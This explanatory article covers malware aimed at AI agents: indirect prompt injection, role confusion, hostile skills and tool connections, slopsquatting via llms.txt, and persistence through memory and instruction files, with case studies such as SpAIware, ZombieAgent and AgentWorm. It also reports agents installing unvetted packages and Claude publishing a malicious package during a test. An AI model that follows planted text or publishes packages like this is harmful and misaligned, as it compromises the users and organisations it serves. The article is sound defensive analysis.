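# Malware aimed at AI agents: persistence, spread and remote control

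## AI agents and the basic terms of malware

An AI agent is a language model running in software that lets it use tools and act over many steps with little supervision. The model itself only produces text, by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The software turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file, sending an email or running a command. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, manage calendars and sort mail.

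Malware is much older than AI agents. In a 2013 guide for incident responders, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defined it as a program that someone covertly inserts into another program to destroy data, run intrusive programs or otherwise compromise the victim's data, applications or operating system. That definition doesn't fit AI agents well, because an agent may act on a paragraph of ordinary English in an email, which is not a program in the usual sense.

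### The parts of an agent

In May 2026 six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The guidance describes an agent as a model with external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows, plus the privileges that let it act. For security, it helps to divide an agent into slightly finer parts and ask who can write to each one.

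| Part | What it does | Who can put text or code there |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the next output from the text in front of it | The company that trained it |
| Context window | Holds all the text the model takes into account when it produces its next output | Everyone who can write to any other part |
| Tools | Let the agent read files, search the web, send mail or run commands | The tool's maker, and the author of anything the tool fetches |
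| Memory | Keeps notes from one session for later ones | The agent, drawing on whatever it has read |
| Instruction file | Gives the agent standing rules, which it loads at the start of every session | The user, colleagues, and any program with write access to the file |
| Skill | Adds a new ability through an installable package of instructions, sometimes with code | Its publisher, who may be a stranger |
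| Message channels | Carry email, chat and messages from other agents | Anyone who has the address |

Most of these parts influence the model through the context window. The software copies the text of the memory and the instruction file into the window, and the model receives them only as part of one long sequence. Some agents also start sub-agents to handle parts of a task, and each sub-agent works from a window that another agent has partly filled.

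Tools matter because they allow hostile text to lead to actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, uses the term "action boundary" for the interfaces through which an agent reaches protected resources. These cover file access, command execution, network communication and changes to stored state. Stored state matters here because a note written to memory today can change what the agent does next week. Hostile text that never leads to an action across this boundary can still corrupt the agent's answer, but it cannot access a file or send a message.

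### One email, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's latest email. Before the model produces anything, the software loads the context window with the developer's instructions, the user's instruction file, some notes from memory, descriptions of the available tools and skills, and finally the request. The user has chosen, more or less deliberately, to trust the sources of all this text.

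The model first requests a tool to fetch the newest message from this sender. The software checks that the agent may read the mailbox, logs in with the user's credentials and fetches the message. This is the agent's first use of a permission, and the user wanted it.

Next, the software copies the email into the context window. The supplier, or perhaps someone who had broken into the supplier's account, wrote this outside text, which now sits in the same sequence as the user's request. The model writes a summary, the software displays it, and the task ends.

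To produce the summary, the agent needed only permission to read, but agents often have many more permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners cite an email assistant that can write to any inbox and a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings as examples of overly broad access. An agent keeps such permissions while the model processes a stranger's text. If the model then outputs a request to forward a file, the software receives a well-formed request from an agent authorized to make it. The agencies mention a worse case, in which malicious instructions in a phishing email lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

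### Why models confuse instructions with data

The phishing email is an example of prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it so that the model treats it as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts it in a web page, document or email that the application later retrieves, and the user is the victim. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the indirect form scales without further effort, since one poisoned page can reach every user whose application retrieves it.

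Developers try to mark who is speaking by wrapping each stretch of text in a role label, such as "user" or "tool output", and they train models to give tool output no authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether a model's internal activations reflect those labels. The researchers put identical passages of web text under different labels and trained simple classifiers to recover the label from the activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the differences that the labels caused.

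The researchers then ran the classifiers on an ordinary conversation about gardening. Under the correct labels, the classifiers gave the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was still 85% when the researchers relabelled the whole conversation as user text, so the style of the text had outweighed its label. This test covered one conversation in one fairly small open model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others. The pattern is also relevant to real attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

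So the labels help but don't fully solve the problem. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about delimiters and written warnings, describing them as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

There is also a theoretical argument that training alone cannot close the gap completely. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the embedding, the step that converts each token into a vector of numbers. The word "send" gets the same vector whether the user wrote it or a stranger did. They then treat the recovery of a text's origin as a statistical test. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest error rate that any test can achieve is

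P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the model's representations of trusted and untrusted text lie. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.9, even the best possible test gets the origin wrong 5% of the time, and the error vanishes only at 1.

The overlap is certain for the raw token vectors, because trusted and untrusted text share a vocabulary. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that it persists in the deeper layers, where the model has mixed in position and context. The gardening result makes this assumption plausible for current models but cannot show that every future model must share the flaw. The theorem concerns perfect prevention, so it does not estimate how rare successful attacks might become. It also does not apply to designs that enforce the separation by construction,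 such as those that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders or leave decisions about tool use to a program outside the model.

A rule against following any instruction found in outside text would not work well either. Agents learn to use unfamiliar services by reading their documentation, and tool descriptions and skills are also instructions from outside. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes this point and adds that separating instructions from data, even if achieved, would not be enough, because false data can corrupt an action without containing an instruction. For example, an invoice with the wrong bank account number could lead an agent to send money to the wrong account.

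### What the comparison with SQL injection gets wrong

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker enters a fragment of SQL into an input such as a web form, a careless program pastes it into a query, and the database runs it as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the structure of the query first and supplying the user's input separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command.

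The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned against the analogy between prompt injection and SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, reports that many people with experience in web security think the two are the same kind of problem. The post argues that this is dangerous because they will expect the same kind of fix. A database engine processes commands and data differently, so a fix can enforce that separation. In a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Detecting attacks, training models to rank instructions above data and marking the data all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C does not say the problem is insoluble, but calls it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the way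 developers can mitigate SQL injection.

Other researchers keep the comparison with SQL injection but reach much the same conclusion. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) places both attacks in an old family where control and data share a single channel. A parser can tell the two apart in SQL because SQL has a grammar. Natural language has no such grammar, so the paper concludes that developers must enforce the separation outside the model. David C also wants deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what a system can do whatever the model outputs, so the disagreement is mostly about the name. The name does hide a difference in scale, however. Brodt and colleagues note that SQL injection usually stays within the database, while prompt injection extends to whatever permissions and tools the application has.

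The NCSC post replaces the analogy with the "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its powers. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks they cannot fix this flaw in a language model. They should therefore reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and consider leaving the model out where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The post also cites a rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In the supplier example, the agent would lose its right to forward files once the email entered the context window. The rule is sound, but it makes an email assistant much less useful, since the assistant cannot act on the mail it has read.

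The centre's later advice is similar. The joint guidance of May 2026, which it co-wrote, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that in August 2026 the centre urged human oversight, tight access controls and sandboxing, which confines a program to an isolated environment whose contents cannot change the system outside it.

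### The vocabulary of malware

The names for types of malware come from attacks on ordinary computers. The definitions below follow NIST, except the last, which comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Information stealers*.

- A virus copies itself into other programs or files, and often needs a person to open or run one of them.
- A worm copies itself to new victims without a person spreading it.
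- A trojan looks harmless, hides a malicious purpose and does not copy itself.
- A backdoor waits for commands from an attacker and carries them out on the infected machine.
- A bot is a kind of backdoor that makes the infected machine attack others.
- An infostealer secretly collects information from the victim's device, such as passwords, session cookies, chat logs and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets.

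In 2013 NIST observed that many, if not most, attacks combined these types, and advised organisations not to spend much time classifying them. It is often more useful to ask what can happen after the initial compromise, and three terms describe most of it.

Persistence is the ability of a compromise to survive the end of a session or a restart. *Persistence*, an entry in the catalogues of attacker techniques maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, also includes survival through changed credentials and other interruptions. A model usually carries nothing from one session to the next except what the software stores, so hostile text has to be stored somewhere the agent will read again. This can be outside the agent's own memory. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in a short essay also titled *The Promptware Kill Chain*, give the example of an infected email archive, which restarts the attack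 each time the agent summarises old mail.

Command and control, or C2, is a channel through which an attacker sends new orders to a compromised system. Without one, malware can do only what its author wrote into it at the start. MITRE notes that attackers commonly try to make C2 traffic look normal.

Propagation is the spread of a compromise from one agent, user or machine to another. For example, an email assistant might copy hostile text into the messages it sends.

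### Attacks through text and attacks through code

Attackers can target an AI agent with malicious text that acts through the model, or with ordinary malicious code that attacks the software or machine around the model.

Brodt and colleagues call the text-borne kind promptware, which they define as malicious instructions that work through an application's language model and behave like malware. They divide such attacks into stages, which they call the "promptware kill chain". Their definition excludes conventional exploits, such as those that corrupt a program's memory, even when the program contains a language model and the damage is the same. Code-borne attacks on agents include tampering with a tool, putting a malicious script in a skill, and exploiting a bug in the agent's software.

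Text-borne and code-borne attacks call for different defences. Malicious text can act only through the agent's tools and permissions, and because a model's output varies, the same text may work on one occasion and fail on the next. If the agent has no tools, the text can do little more than distort an answer. Malicious code runs whether or not the model reads it, with the permissions of the process that launched it, which may go well beyond the agent's list of tools. A model that resisted every prompt injection would therefore offer no protection against a malicious script in a skill. One incident can also involve both kinds of attack. The phishing email in the agencies' example begins a text-borne attack, which becomes code-borne once the agent has downloaded the malware and the malware runs.

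Malware steered by a model is a third category. The attacker's program consults a language model, perhaps to choose its next move or to rewrite itself, and the victim may not run an agent. The attacker uses AI as a tool rather than targeting it, as with a worm that uses a model to plan how to spread across ordinary computers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats the security of agents separately from the risk of attackers using agents for offensive operations. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, also lists malware that uses AI to avoid detection separately from prompt injection.

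## How malicious instructions and code reach an agent

An agent takes in outside text and code as it works, so an attacker often does not need to break into it. The agent retrieves web pages and files, receives messages, loads skills and tool connections, and installs software that documentation recommends. Each route relies on a different kind of trust, so a check that protects one may not protect another.

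### Content the agent retrieves

An agent that fetches a page or opens a file treats the text as material for its task. An attacker can exploit this by writing somewhere the agent will read, such as their own website, a comment on someone else's, or a contribution to shared code. They don't need a password or access to the victim's machine.

It is hard to stop an agent from trusting material even when the user already suspects it. The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, demonstrated an attack on coding agents that were checking a third-party software library for security problems. Text the attacker had placed in the library's source code caused the attacker's code to run on the machine doing the checking. The attack worked against Anthropic's Claude Code, with several models including Claude Opus 4.8, and against OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. It needed no skill, plugin or altered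 configuration file, so banning every extension would not have prevented it.

Checking the source afterwards may not reveal what an agent read, because a website can show agents and people different content. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) cites an October 2025 demonstration by the security company SPLX, in which a website gave AI crawlers fabricated content but showed human visitors a different page. The AI systems then repeated the fabricated content as fact. An investigator therefore needs a record of the text the agent received.

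The check that breaks the assumption has to run outside the model. Software can record where each piece of text came from and reduce the agent's privileges to match the source, a rule that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cites. This interferes much less with reviewing code than with handling email, since an agent can read a library in a sandbox with no credentials and no network connection.

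### Messages from people and other agents

An agent that acts on messages relies on the sender being who they appear to be and having the right to ask. Anyone can write to a public support address or file a ticket in a public project, but to post in an internal chat, an attacker needs a stolen account or control of an agent that already takes part.

Authenticating senders stops simple impersonation, but it establishes only which account sent a message. The supplier's email in the earlier example would pass the check if an intruder had sent it from the supplier's real account. Similarly, a sub-agent that has summarised a hostile web page may pass the page's malicious instruction to the agent that started it, and signing that message would prove only that the sub-agent had sent it.

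A better check lets an agent use the information in a message without treating the message as authority to act. An agent can learn from a message that an invoice has arrived, but the authority to pay it should come from the user or from a rule the user set earlier. Ordinary code can enforce this by refusing a payment to any account the user has not approved.

### Skills and tool connections

Installing a skill involves more deliberate trust than reading a page. The user accepts the publisher's description of what the package does, and the agent then follows the package's instructions during normal operation. An attacker must persuade someone to install a malicious skill or take over the account of a publisher people already trust.

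Reviewing a package before installation helps only if the agent later runs the reviewed copy. Organisations can ensure this by pinning, which means accepting one exact version and rejecting any other until a person has reviewed it. A digital signature shows only that the package came from a particular publisher and that nobody has altered it since, so it doesn't protect against a malicious publisher.

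Pinning works less well for tool connections. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. Part of the tool then runs on someone else's server, where the owner or an intruder can change what it returns without changing anything on the user's machine. The results therefore need the same treatment as any other retrieved content, even when the user chose the service carefully. Any code that comes with a skill or connection also needs its own sandbox.

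### Names that nobody controls

A less familiar problem is that genuine, well-meant documentation can lead an agent to an attacker. Documentation often includes instructions to install a package by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. If nobody has registered that name, whoever registers it first controls what gets installed. Similarly, if the documentation links to a web domain that has expired, whoever registers the domain next controls what the link leads to.

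TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* attributes unclaimed names to human error, renamed or abandoned packages, copying mistakes and documentation that a language model made up. Models invent package names often enough that registering those names has its own term, "slopsquatting". Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an extension of this practice to web addresses, which it calls "phantom squatting". A model may invent a plausible domain for a real company, and an attacker can then register it.

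In this attack, the agent correctly copies a name from the vendor's official page, whereas in typosquatting, an older trick, the attacker registers a misspelled name and waits for somebody to mistype. The agent treats every name in the vendor's documentation as the vendor's own, so the attacker only has to register one that is still unclaimed and doesn't need to breach the vendor's website.

Much of the recent concern is about llms.txt, a site guide written for AI systems. Jeremy Howard of Answer.AI proposed the format in September 2024. According to Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026), the file holds a title, a short summary and annotated links to the important pages. Software companies often add installation steps so that an agent does not have to read the full manual.

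Few people may ever look at these files. Common Crawl, which archives the public web, examined 584,107 of them and found that plugins had generated two thirds. Only a few contained prompt injections, which suggests that deliberate planting is still rare in this format. Webhosting.today points out that the specification provides no way to sign a file or check its integrity. But a signature would not have solved the problem of unclaimed names, because it would have certified the vendor's outdated instruction as authentic without checking whether the package belonged to the vendor.

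### The llms.txt study of August 2026

Alon Hertz and colleagues at Pandex, an Israeli startup, measured how often that link fails. They began with about 15,000 companies and collected llms.txt files from 6,214 live domains, according to a Japanese account of the study, *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク 未登録パッケージを正規文書が指示、Fortune 500環境でコード実行を確認* (三村, 2026). The domains belonged to defence contractors, large technology companies and members of the Fortune 500.

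The researchers looked for package names, domains and subdomains that an outsider could claim. They found them in 120 files, each on a different site, or on roughly 2% of the domains. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* gives a figure of 237, which appears to count individual references rather than files, or about two per faulty file. Some published accounts put the total number of files at 8,265 and others at 8,565, a difference too small to affect the result.

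Hertz's team then registered a handful of the available names and published packages under them that did nothing except report back when a machine ran them. The first report arrived within four minutes, from what Hertz identified as a Fortune 500 company, and a report from another came within the hour. A few dozen more arrived over time, some from startups. The researchers did not try to enter the systems, stay on them or take data.

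A report like this does not by itself show that an AI agent was responsible, because security companies routinely download new packages to inspect them. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes an unrelated incident during an Anthropic test. Claude found a document recommending a Python package that did not exist, and published a malicious package under that name on the real registry. Fifteen outside systems downloaded it in about an hour, including at least one security company's scanner.

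According to *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026), the Pandex packages logged each download and the chain of programs that had started the installation. These chains included Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. This is the study's best evidence that agents were involved. The logs do not show whether a person approved the installation, or whether the agent found the package's name in llms.txt rather than in another copy of the same documentation.

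In a separate set of trials, the researchers tested five configurations of leading models in two command-line agent programs, using tasks that mentioned a vendor only by name. 三村 reports that in some cases the agents looked up the official documentation unprompted and installed the unregistered package. A user could therefore set off the whole sequence without knowing that an llms.txt file existed.

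The study provides little evidence of how common such installations are. The packages could count machines that ran them, but not agents that read the instructions without acting on them, so the installation rate can't be calculated. The companies are unnamed because they were still fixing the problem, so outsiders cannot confirm Hertz's identification of them. Ahrefs' *97% of llms.txt Files Never Get Read (137,000 Sites Analyzed)* gives another reason not to extrapolate from the number of faulty files. However, the 97% figure covers websites in general, and an installation guide for developers is more likely than most pages to attract a coding agent.

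Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, expects attackers to exploit the weakness. He compares it to the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, in which intruders hid malicious code in updates from a maker of network software. The comparison is fair in terms of possible reach, but the llms.txt route is easier because the SolarWinds attackers had to get inside the vendor first. The researchers found that at least one outsider had already published a malicious npm package under a name that an agent could have taken from the documentation of Clerk, an authentication service.

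Clerk has since corrected its documentation to identify the official package. TechRadar recommends that other companies clean up their files too, and that agents stop treating documentation as instructions to execute, though it doubts that the second change will come soon. In the meantime, the organisation running an agent can let it install only from a list of approved packages, or block packages that are only hours or days old. The second rule would have blocked the installation that Hertz's team saw after four minutes, although a package's age is not evidence of who owns it.

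### Why entry is not yet compromise

Once hostile text has entered the context window, the model may still ignore the instruction or refuse it. If the model does produce the harmful request, the agent may lack the necessary tool, or the software may deny permission. A person may also decline to approve the action. For a text-borne attack, the chance of compromise is a product of these steps:

P(compromise) = P(read) × P(followed) × P(permitted) × P(approved)

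Each term after the first is conditional on the steps before it. If any term is zero, the attack fails. For example, an agent that cannot run commands or install packages cannot install the wrong package, even if it trusts the documentation completely. Permissions are the easiest term for a defender to reduce to zero, because ordinary code decides them and gives the same result on every run.

Refusal is less dependable, and how well it works depends on the route. Developers can train a model to resist text that tries to divert it from the user's request, but the faulty installation guides contained no such text. Installing the package was a reasonable way to do what the user had asked, and nothing in the wording showed that the package name was unregistered.

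Human approval has a similar weakness. A reviewer has a fair chance of noticing that an agent asked to summarise an email is trying to forward a file, but a request to install a package named in the vendor's own manual looks routine. Hertz told an interviewer that agents treat vendor documentation "as ground truth" and that the people supervising them don't question it either. Some settings also leave many approval decisions to software instead of the user. The AI Now Institute's attack worked in two of them, Claude Code's "auto-mode" and Codex's "auto-review".

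A malicious package that is already running has passed all these steps, but a sandbox may still confine it. A report back to Hertz's server proved that code had run and could reach the internet, but some of the machines that reported back may have been sandboxes where the code could not reach anything valuable.

### What an attack success rate measures

The usual measure of the "followed" step is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack reached its defined goal. A demonstration such as the AI Now Institute's shows that an attack can succeed, but estimating its success rate requires running many trials and counting the failures. Even with many trials, the rate depends heavily on which attacks are tested, as the role-confusion experiments showed.

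The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and an 87% chance in a hundred. An attacker can easily send a hundred malicious messages to a mailbox that accepts mail from anyone, but may get only one attempt at a code review that an organisation runs once on a fixed version of a library.

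Real attempts are not independent. Repeating a text that the model has already resisted will usually gain an attacker less than the formula implies. Revising the text after seeing the outcome may gain more, because the attacker learns from each failure. A test with a fixed set of attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, so it can make a model look safer than it would be against someone who adapts. Two models' published rates are comparable only if the testers allowed the same number of attempts, gave attackers the same freedom to adapt and counted the same outcome as success. For example, one test may count a harmful request from the model as a success, while another counts only an action that the software carried out.

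## How a compromise survives a restart

When a session ends, the software discards the context window, including any hostile text in it. The model doesn't retain the text either, because using a model doesn't change its weights. Similarly, a reboot erases ordinary malware that exists only in a computer's working memory.

Restarting an agent gives it a new context window, but malicious instructions can return when the software copies saved text into that window. The text may come from outside documents that the agent retrieves again, from its long-term memory, or from its instruction files and skills. Malicious code on the host computer can also survive a restart without passing through the context window.

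Brodt and colleagues distinguish two forms of persistence. In retrieval-dependent persistence, hostile text sits in a store such as a mailbox and returns only when the application retrieves it, usually because it matches the user's request. In retrieval-independent persistence, the application loads the text into every session, whatever the user asks. Of the 36 attacks and studies they catalogued from February 2023 to January 2026, nine were retrieval-dependent and six were retrieval-independent. Nineteen showed no persistence.

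According to Brodt and colleagues, the hostile text returns only with some probability in the retrieval-dependent form, but is guaranteed to return in the retrieval-independent form. Even then, the model may ignore it.

### Outside documents

An attacker's email stays in the mailbox after the agent has read it, and a calendar invitation or shared document can persist too. An ordinary request, such as a search through last month's mail, can bring the hostile text back into the agent's context. The attacker usually can't control when that happens or whether the application ranks the message highly enough to select it.

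The owner of the mailbox or shared drive can open the document but may not see the malicious text, because attackers can hide it from human readers. Deleting the document clears the compromise if someone can identify the document and has the right to delete it. A search index may keep a copy of the deleted document until someone rebuilds the index. The victim can't delete a page on the attacker's own website, so the agent's operator has to block access to it.

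The counterpart in conventional malware is an infected file on a shared drive, which does nothing until somebody opens it and can then reinfect a freshly cleaned computer.

### Long-term memory

Whether a planted memory returns every time depends on how the software loads memories. Tenable's *HackedGPT* reports that ChatGPT has memory switched on by default and gives the model saved memories as fixed context before each response. A planted memory in ChatGPT is therefore retrieval-independent, meaning that it reaches the model whatever the user asks. Selective systems such as Mem0 pick the memories most similar to the user's request, so a planted memory returns only when it is among the closest matches. Brodt and colleagues treat an application's long-term memory as retrieval-independent, which fits ChatGPT better than it fits selective systems.

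In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured how much memory selection matters. They mixed planted memories with harmless ones and had a separate model choose which to load into a new conversation. It loaded the planted memory for 90% to 98% of related requests but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Once loaded, the planted memory changed the assistant's behaviour in 42% to 89% of conversations about a related subject and in 0% to 17% of the others. So even when software loads every memory every time, a planted one will often have no effect on an unrelated task.

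In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five open-source memory systems over longer sequences of work. They placed one hostile text in a tool result during the first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. Each new session had a fresh context window and whatever the memory system retrieved. In a further round, an automated process rewrote the hostile text to suit each memory system. The table gives results for agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

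| Memory system | Later tasks in which the system retrieved the original text | Share of those retrievals in which the agent acted on it | Same share for the rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 23% | 47% |
| Memora | 86% | 24% | 32% |
| Letta | 65% | 24% | 64% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 23% | 30% |

The retrieval rates differ partly because the systems return different things. A-MEM searches notes of whole sessions, so it often returns the hostile text with them. Graphiti also stores full records, but it returns short facts drawn from them, which may omit the hostile text.

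Retrieval of the planted text became less likely as memory filled up. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 harmless conversations, Letta's retrieval rate fell from 56% to 8%, and the planted text affected no later task. In Memora, the text still influenced at least one later task in 45% of runs, but only about 5% of individual tasks. Someone who tried one or two tasks after a suspected attack would therefore probably notice nothing wrong.

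*Zombie Agents* (2026) found that truncation, summarisation and retrieval ranking do not reliably remove malicious instructions from an agent's memory. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), writing and retrieving memories aggressively improves agents' performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. Using memory less aggressively would therefore reduce the exposure but make agents worse at long tasks.

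Deleting a planted memory may not be enough to clear the compromise. When an agent retrieves hostile text and acts on it, the memory system may save that session too, creating another entry with the same instruction. In Yang and colleagues' tests, 18% to 40% of the retrievals that contained hostile text included at least one such later entry when the original text was used, and 37% to 63% did when the rewritten text was used, depending on the memory system. Restoring the whole memory from a backup made before the attack would remove these copies, but it would also erase everything useful the agent had stored since then.

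Planting a memory in an agent is much like a conventional attack in which an intruder leaves a forwarding rule in a cloud mailbox. The rule is stored in the account, so wiping the user's laptop doesn't remove it. A planted memory is harder to recognise, however, because it can look like an ordinary user preference.

### SpAIware and ZombieAgent

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and extended it to free and several paid plans that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). The same month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published SpAIware, an early demonstration of spyware that persisted in an assistant's memory. The attack began when a user of the ChatGPT app for macOS had the assistant read an untrusted page or document containing hostile text, which caused ChatGPT to save instructions to memory. From then on, the app sent the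 attacker everything the user typed and every reply, including in new chats.

SpAIware relied on two flaws: outside text could write to memory, and the app could leak data when it loaded an image from an attacker's server. Rehberger recounts the history in the Embrace The Red post *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. Rehberger reported the image leak in April 2023, and OpenAI partly fixed it that December, but only in the web application. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that web pages could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed that report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. Rehberger sent a full demonstration in June, and in September OpenAI fixed the image leak in version 1.2024.247 of the macOS app.

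The update ended the continuous theft of conversations, but untrusted pages could still write to memory. A planted memory could mislead the user, and it could become spyware again if an attacker found another way to send data out.

Users could inspect their saved memories and delete suspicious ones, switch memory off, or start a temporary chat, which didn't use memory. Deleting the chat where the attack happened would not have helped. Masterhacks' *Vulnerabilidad de ChatGPT en macOS podría haber habilitado spyware a largo plazo* quotes OpenAI's explanation that users must delete the memory itself.

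In January 2026 the security company Radware announced ZombieAgent, an attack that again used ChatGPT's memory to steal data (Radware, 2026). By then users could link ChatGPT to services such as Gmail, Outlook and GitHub through connectors, and OpenAI had added two protections. A chat that used a connector could not then use memory, and ChatGPT would not open an attacker's web address stored in memory. But according to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a chat could still read memory first and then use a connector.

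The user only had to share one malicious file with ChatGPT, which then saved the attacker's rules to memory. After that, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each message, even in new chats. One rule made it read an email from the attacker, so the attack combined both forms of persistence. Because of the saved rule, ChatGPT fetched the email every time, rather than only when a request happened to retrieve it. Radware also showed that an attacker could make ChatGPT give harmful advice by altering a stored medical history.

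Radware reported the problem on 26 September 2025. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* confirms that OpenAI released a fix on 16 December. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, OpenAI restricted the agent from opening links that came from emails. If that was the whole fix, then like the SpAIware update, it blocked a route for sending data out but did not stop attackers from writing to memory.

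The user could still inspect saved memories, but the employer had little evidence of what ChatGPT had done with them. Radware notes that because the malicious actions took place in OpenAI's cloud, they left no trace in the user's device logs and produced no traffic through the employer's network.

### Instruction files and skills

An agent loads its instruction files at the start of every session, so any hostile text in them is loaded again after a restart, without the agent having to look it up. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. OpenClaw adds these files to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's request, without checking who last changed them.

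The Hermes agent loads only brief descriptions of its skills at the start of a session and reads a skill's full text when needed. After a restart, a malicious instruction in the full text therefore re-enters the agent's context only when a task leads it to open that skill.

Some agents also load stored text on a timer, so a compromise in a scheduled task list can return without a restart or a request from the user. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) examined three open-source agent frameworks and found 31 kinds of stored text that an agent could alter and the software would later load into the model's context. The software placed 26 of these, including scheduled task lists, in the user's part of the prompt. Models followed hostile text there more often than in the system prompt, although the paper gives no exact rates.

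On a self-hosted agent, anyone with access to the machine can read the instruction files and compare them with any saved earlier versions. Restoring a clean copy removes the hostile text. Uninstalling a malicious skill may leave the text in place, because in one attack that Zhang and colleagues tested, the skill's setup procedure copied it into an instruction file.

The conventional counterpart of a stored instruction is a startup entry, a setting that makes the operating system launch a program whenever the computer starts or the user logs in. The operating system runs the program without evaluating its purpose, while a model may or may not follow the stored instruction on a given restart.

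### AgentWorm's restart test

Zhang and colleagues measured how often that happened. They used three routes to infect OpenClaw agents: a web page, a skill and a direct message from another agent. They tested three malicious actions for each route and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 90 trials. Each trial included five consecutive restarts.

The altered instruction file was still present after the fifth restart in all 90 trials. The agents repeated the stored action at a mean rate of 0.82 when the infection came through a web page, 0.90 through a skill and 0.78 through a direct message.

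The result of 90 out of 90 is unsurprising, since a file stays on disk until something changes it, and nobody tried to clean the agents by, for example, restoring the file or running a scanner. The agents didn't correct the file on their own during five restarts, but the test doesn't show how hard the infection would be to remove. Zhang and colleagues call the result a "permanent backdoor", which goes further than this evidence. Their later projection of an outbreak assumes that people or automated tools clean 5% or 50% of infected agents in each cycle, but they tested neither rate.

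The repeat rates are more informative, but they are averages, and different patterns can produce the same average. If every agent skips the action on about one restart in five, a single restart without the action is weak evidence that an agent is clean. If a fifth of the agents never repeat the action and the rest always do, it is much stronger evidence. The published averages don't show which pattern occurred.

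The rates also depend on the model and the configuration. The study's default model was MiniMax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five tested. In the main experiment, Kimi-K2.5 accepted the malicious change in 65% of trials but carried out the stored action after a restart in 48%, because it often blocked the resulting commands. OpenClaw's optional sandbox prevented the altered file from surviving.

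### Why reading stored text can be dangerous

Zha and Wang argue that reading stored text is itself a risk to integrity. Security engineers usually associate reading with confidentiality, because it reveals data, and writing with integrity, because it changes data. But when an agent reads a file, the text enters the context the model uses to choose its next action, so a hostile file can change the agent's decisions.

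The attack they describe has three steps. Attacker-influenced text enters a file at time t₁, the software loads the file into the model's context at t₂, and the agent takes a high-risk action at t₃, such as sending a message or changing its configuration:

t₁ < t₂ < t₃

The agent may have permission for each of these operations, so a permission system that checks them one by one can allow the whole attack. The steps may also be weeks apart, which makes the attack hard to catch with a filter that examines only the current exchange.

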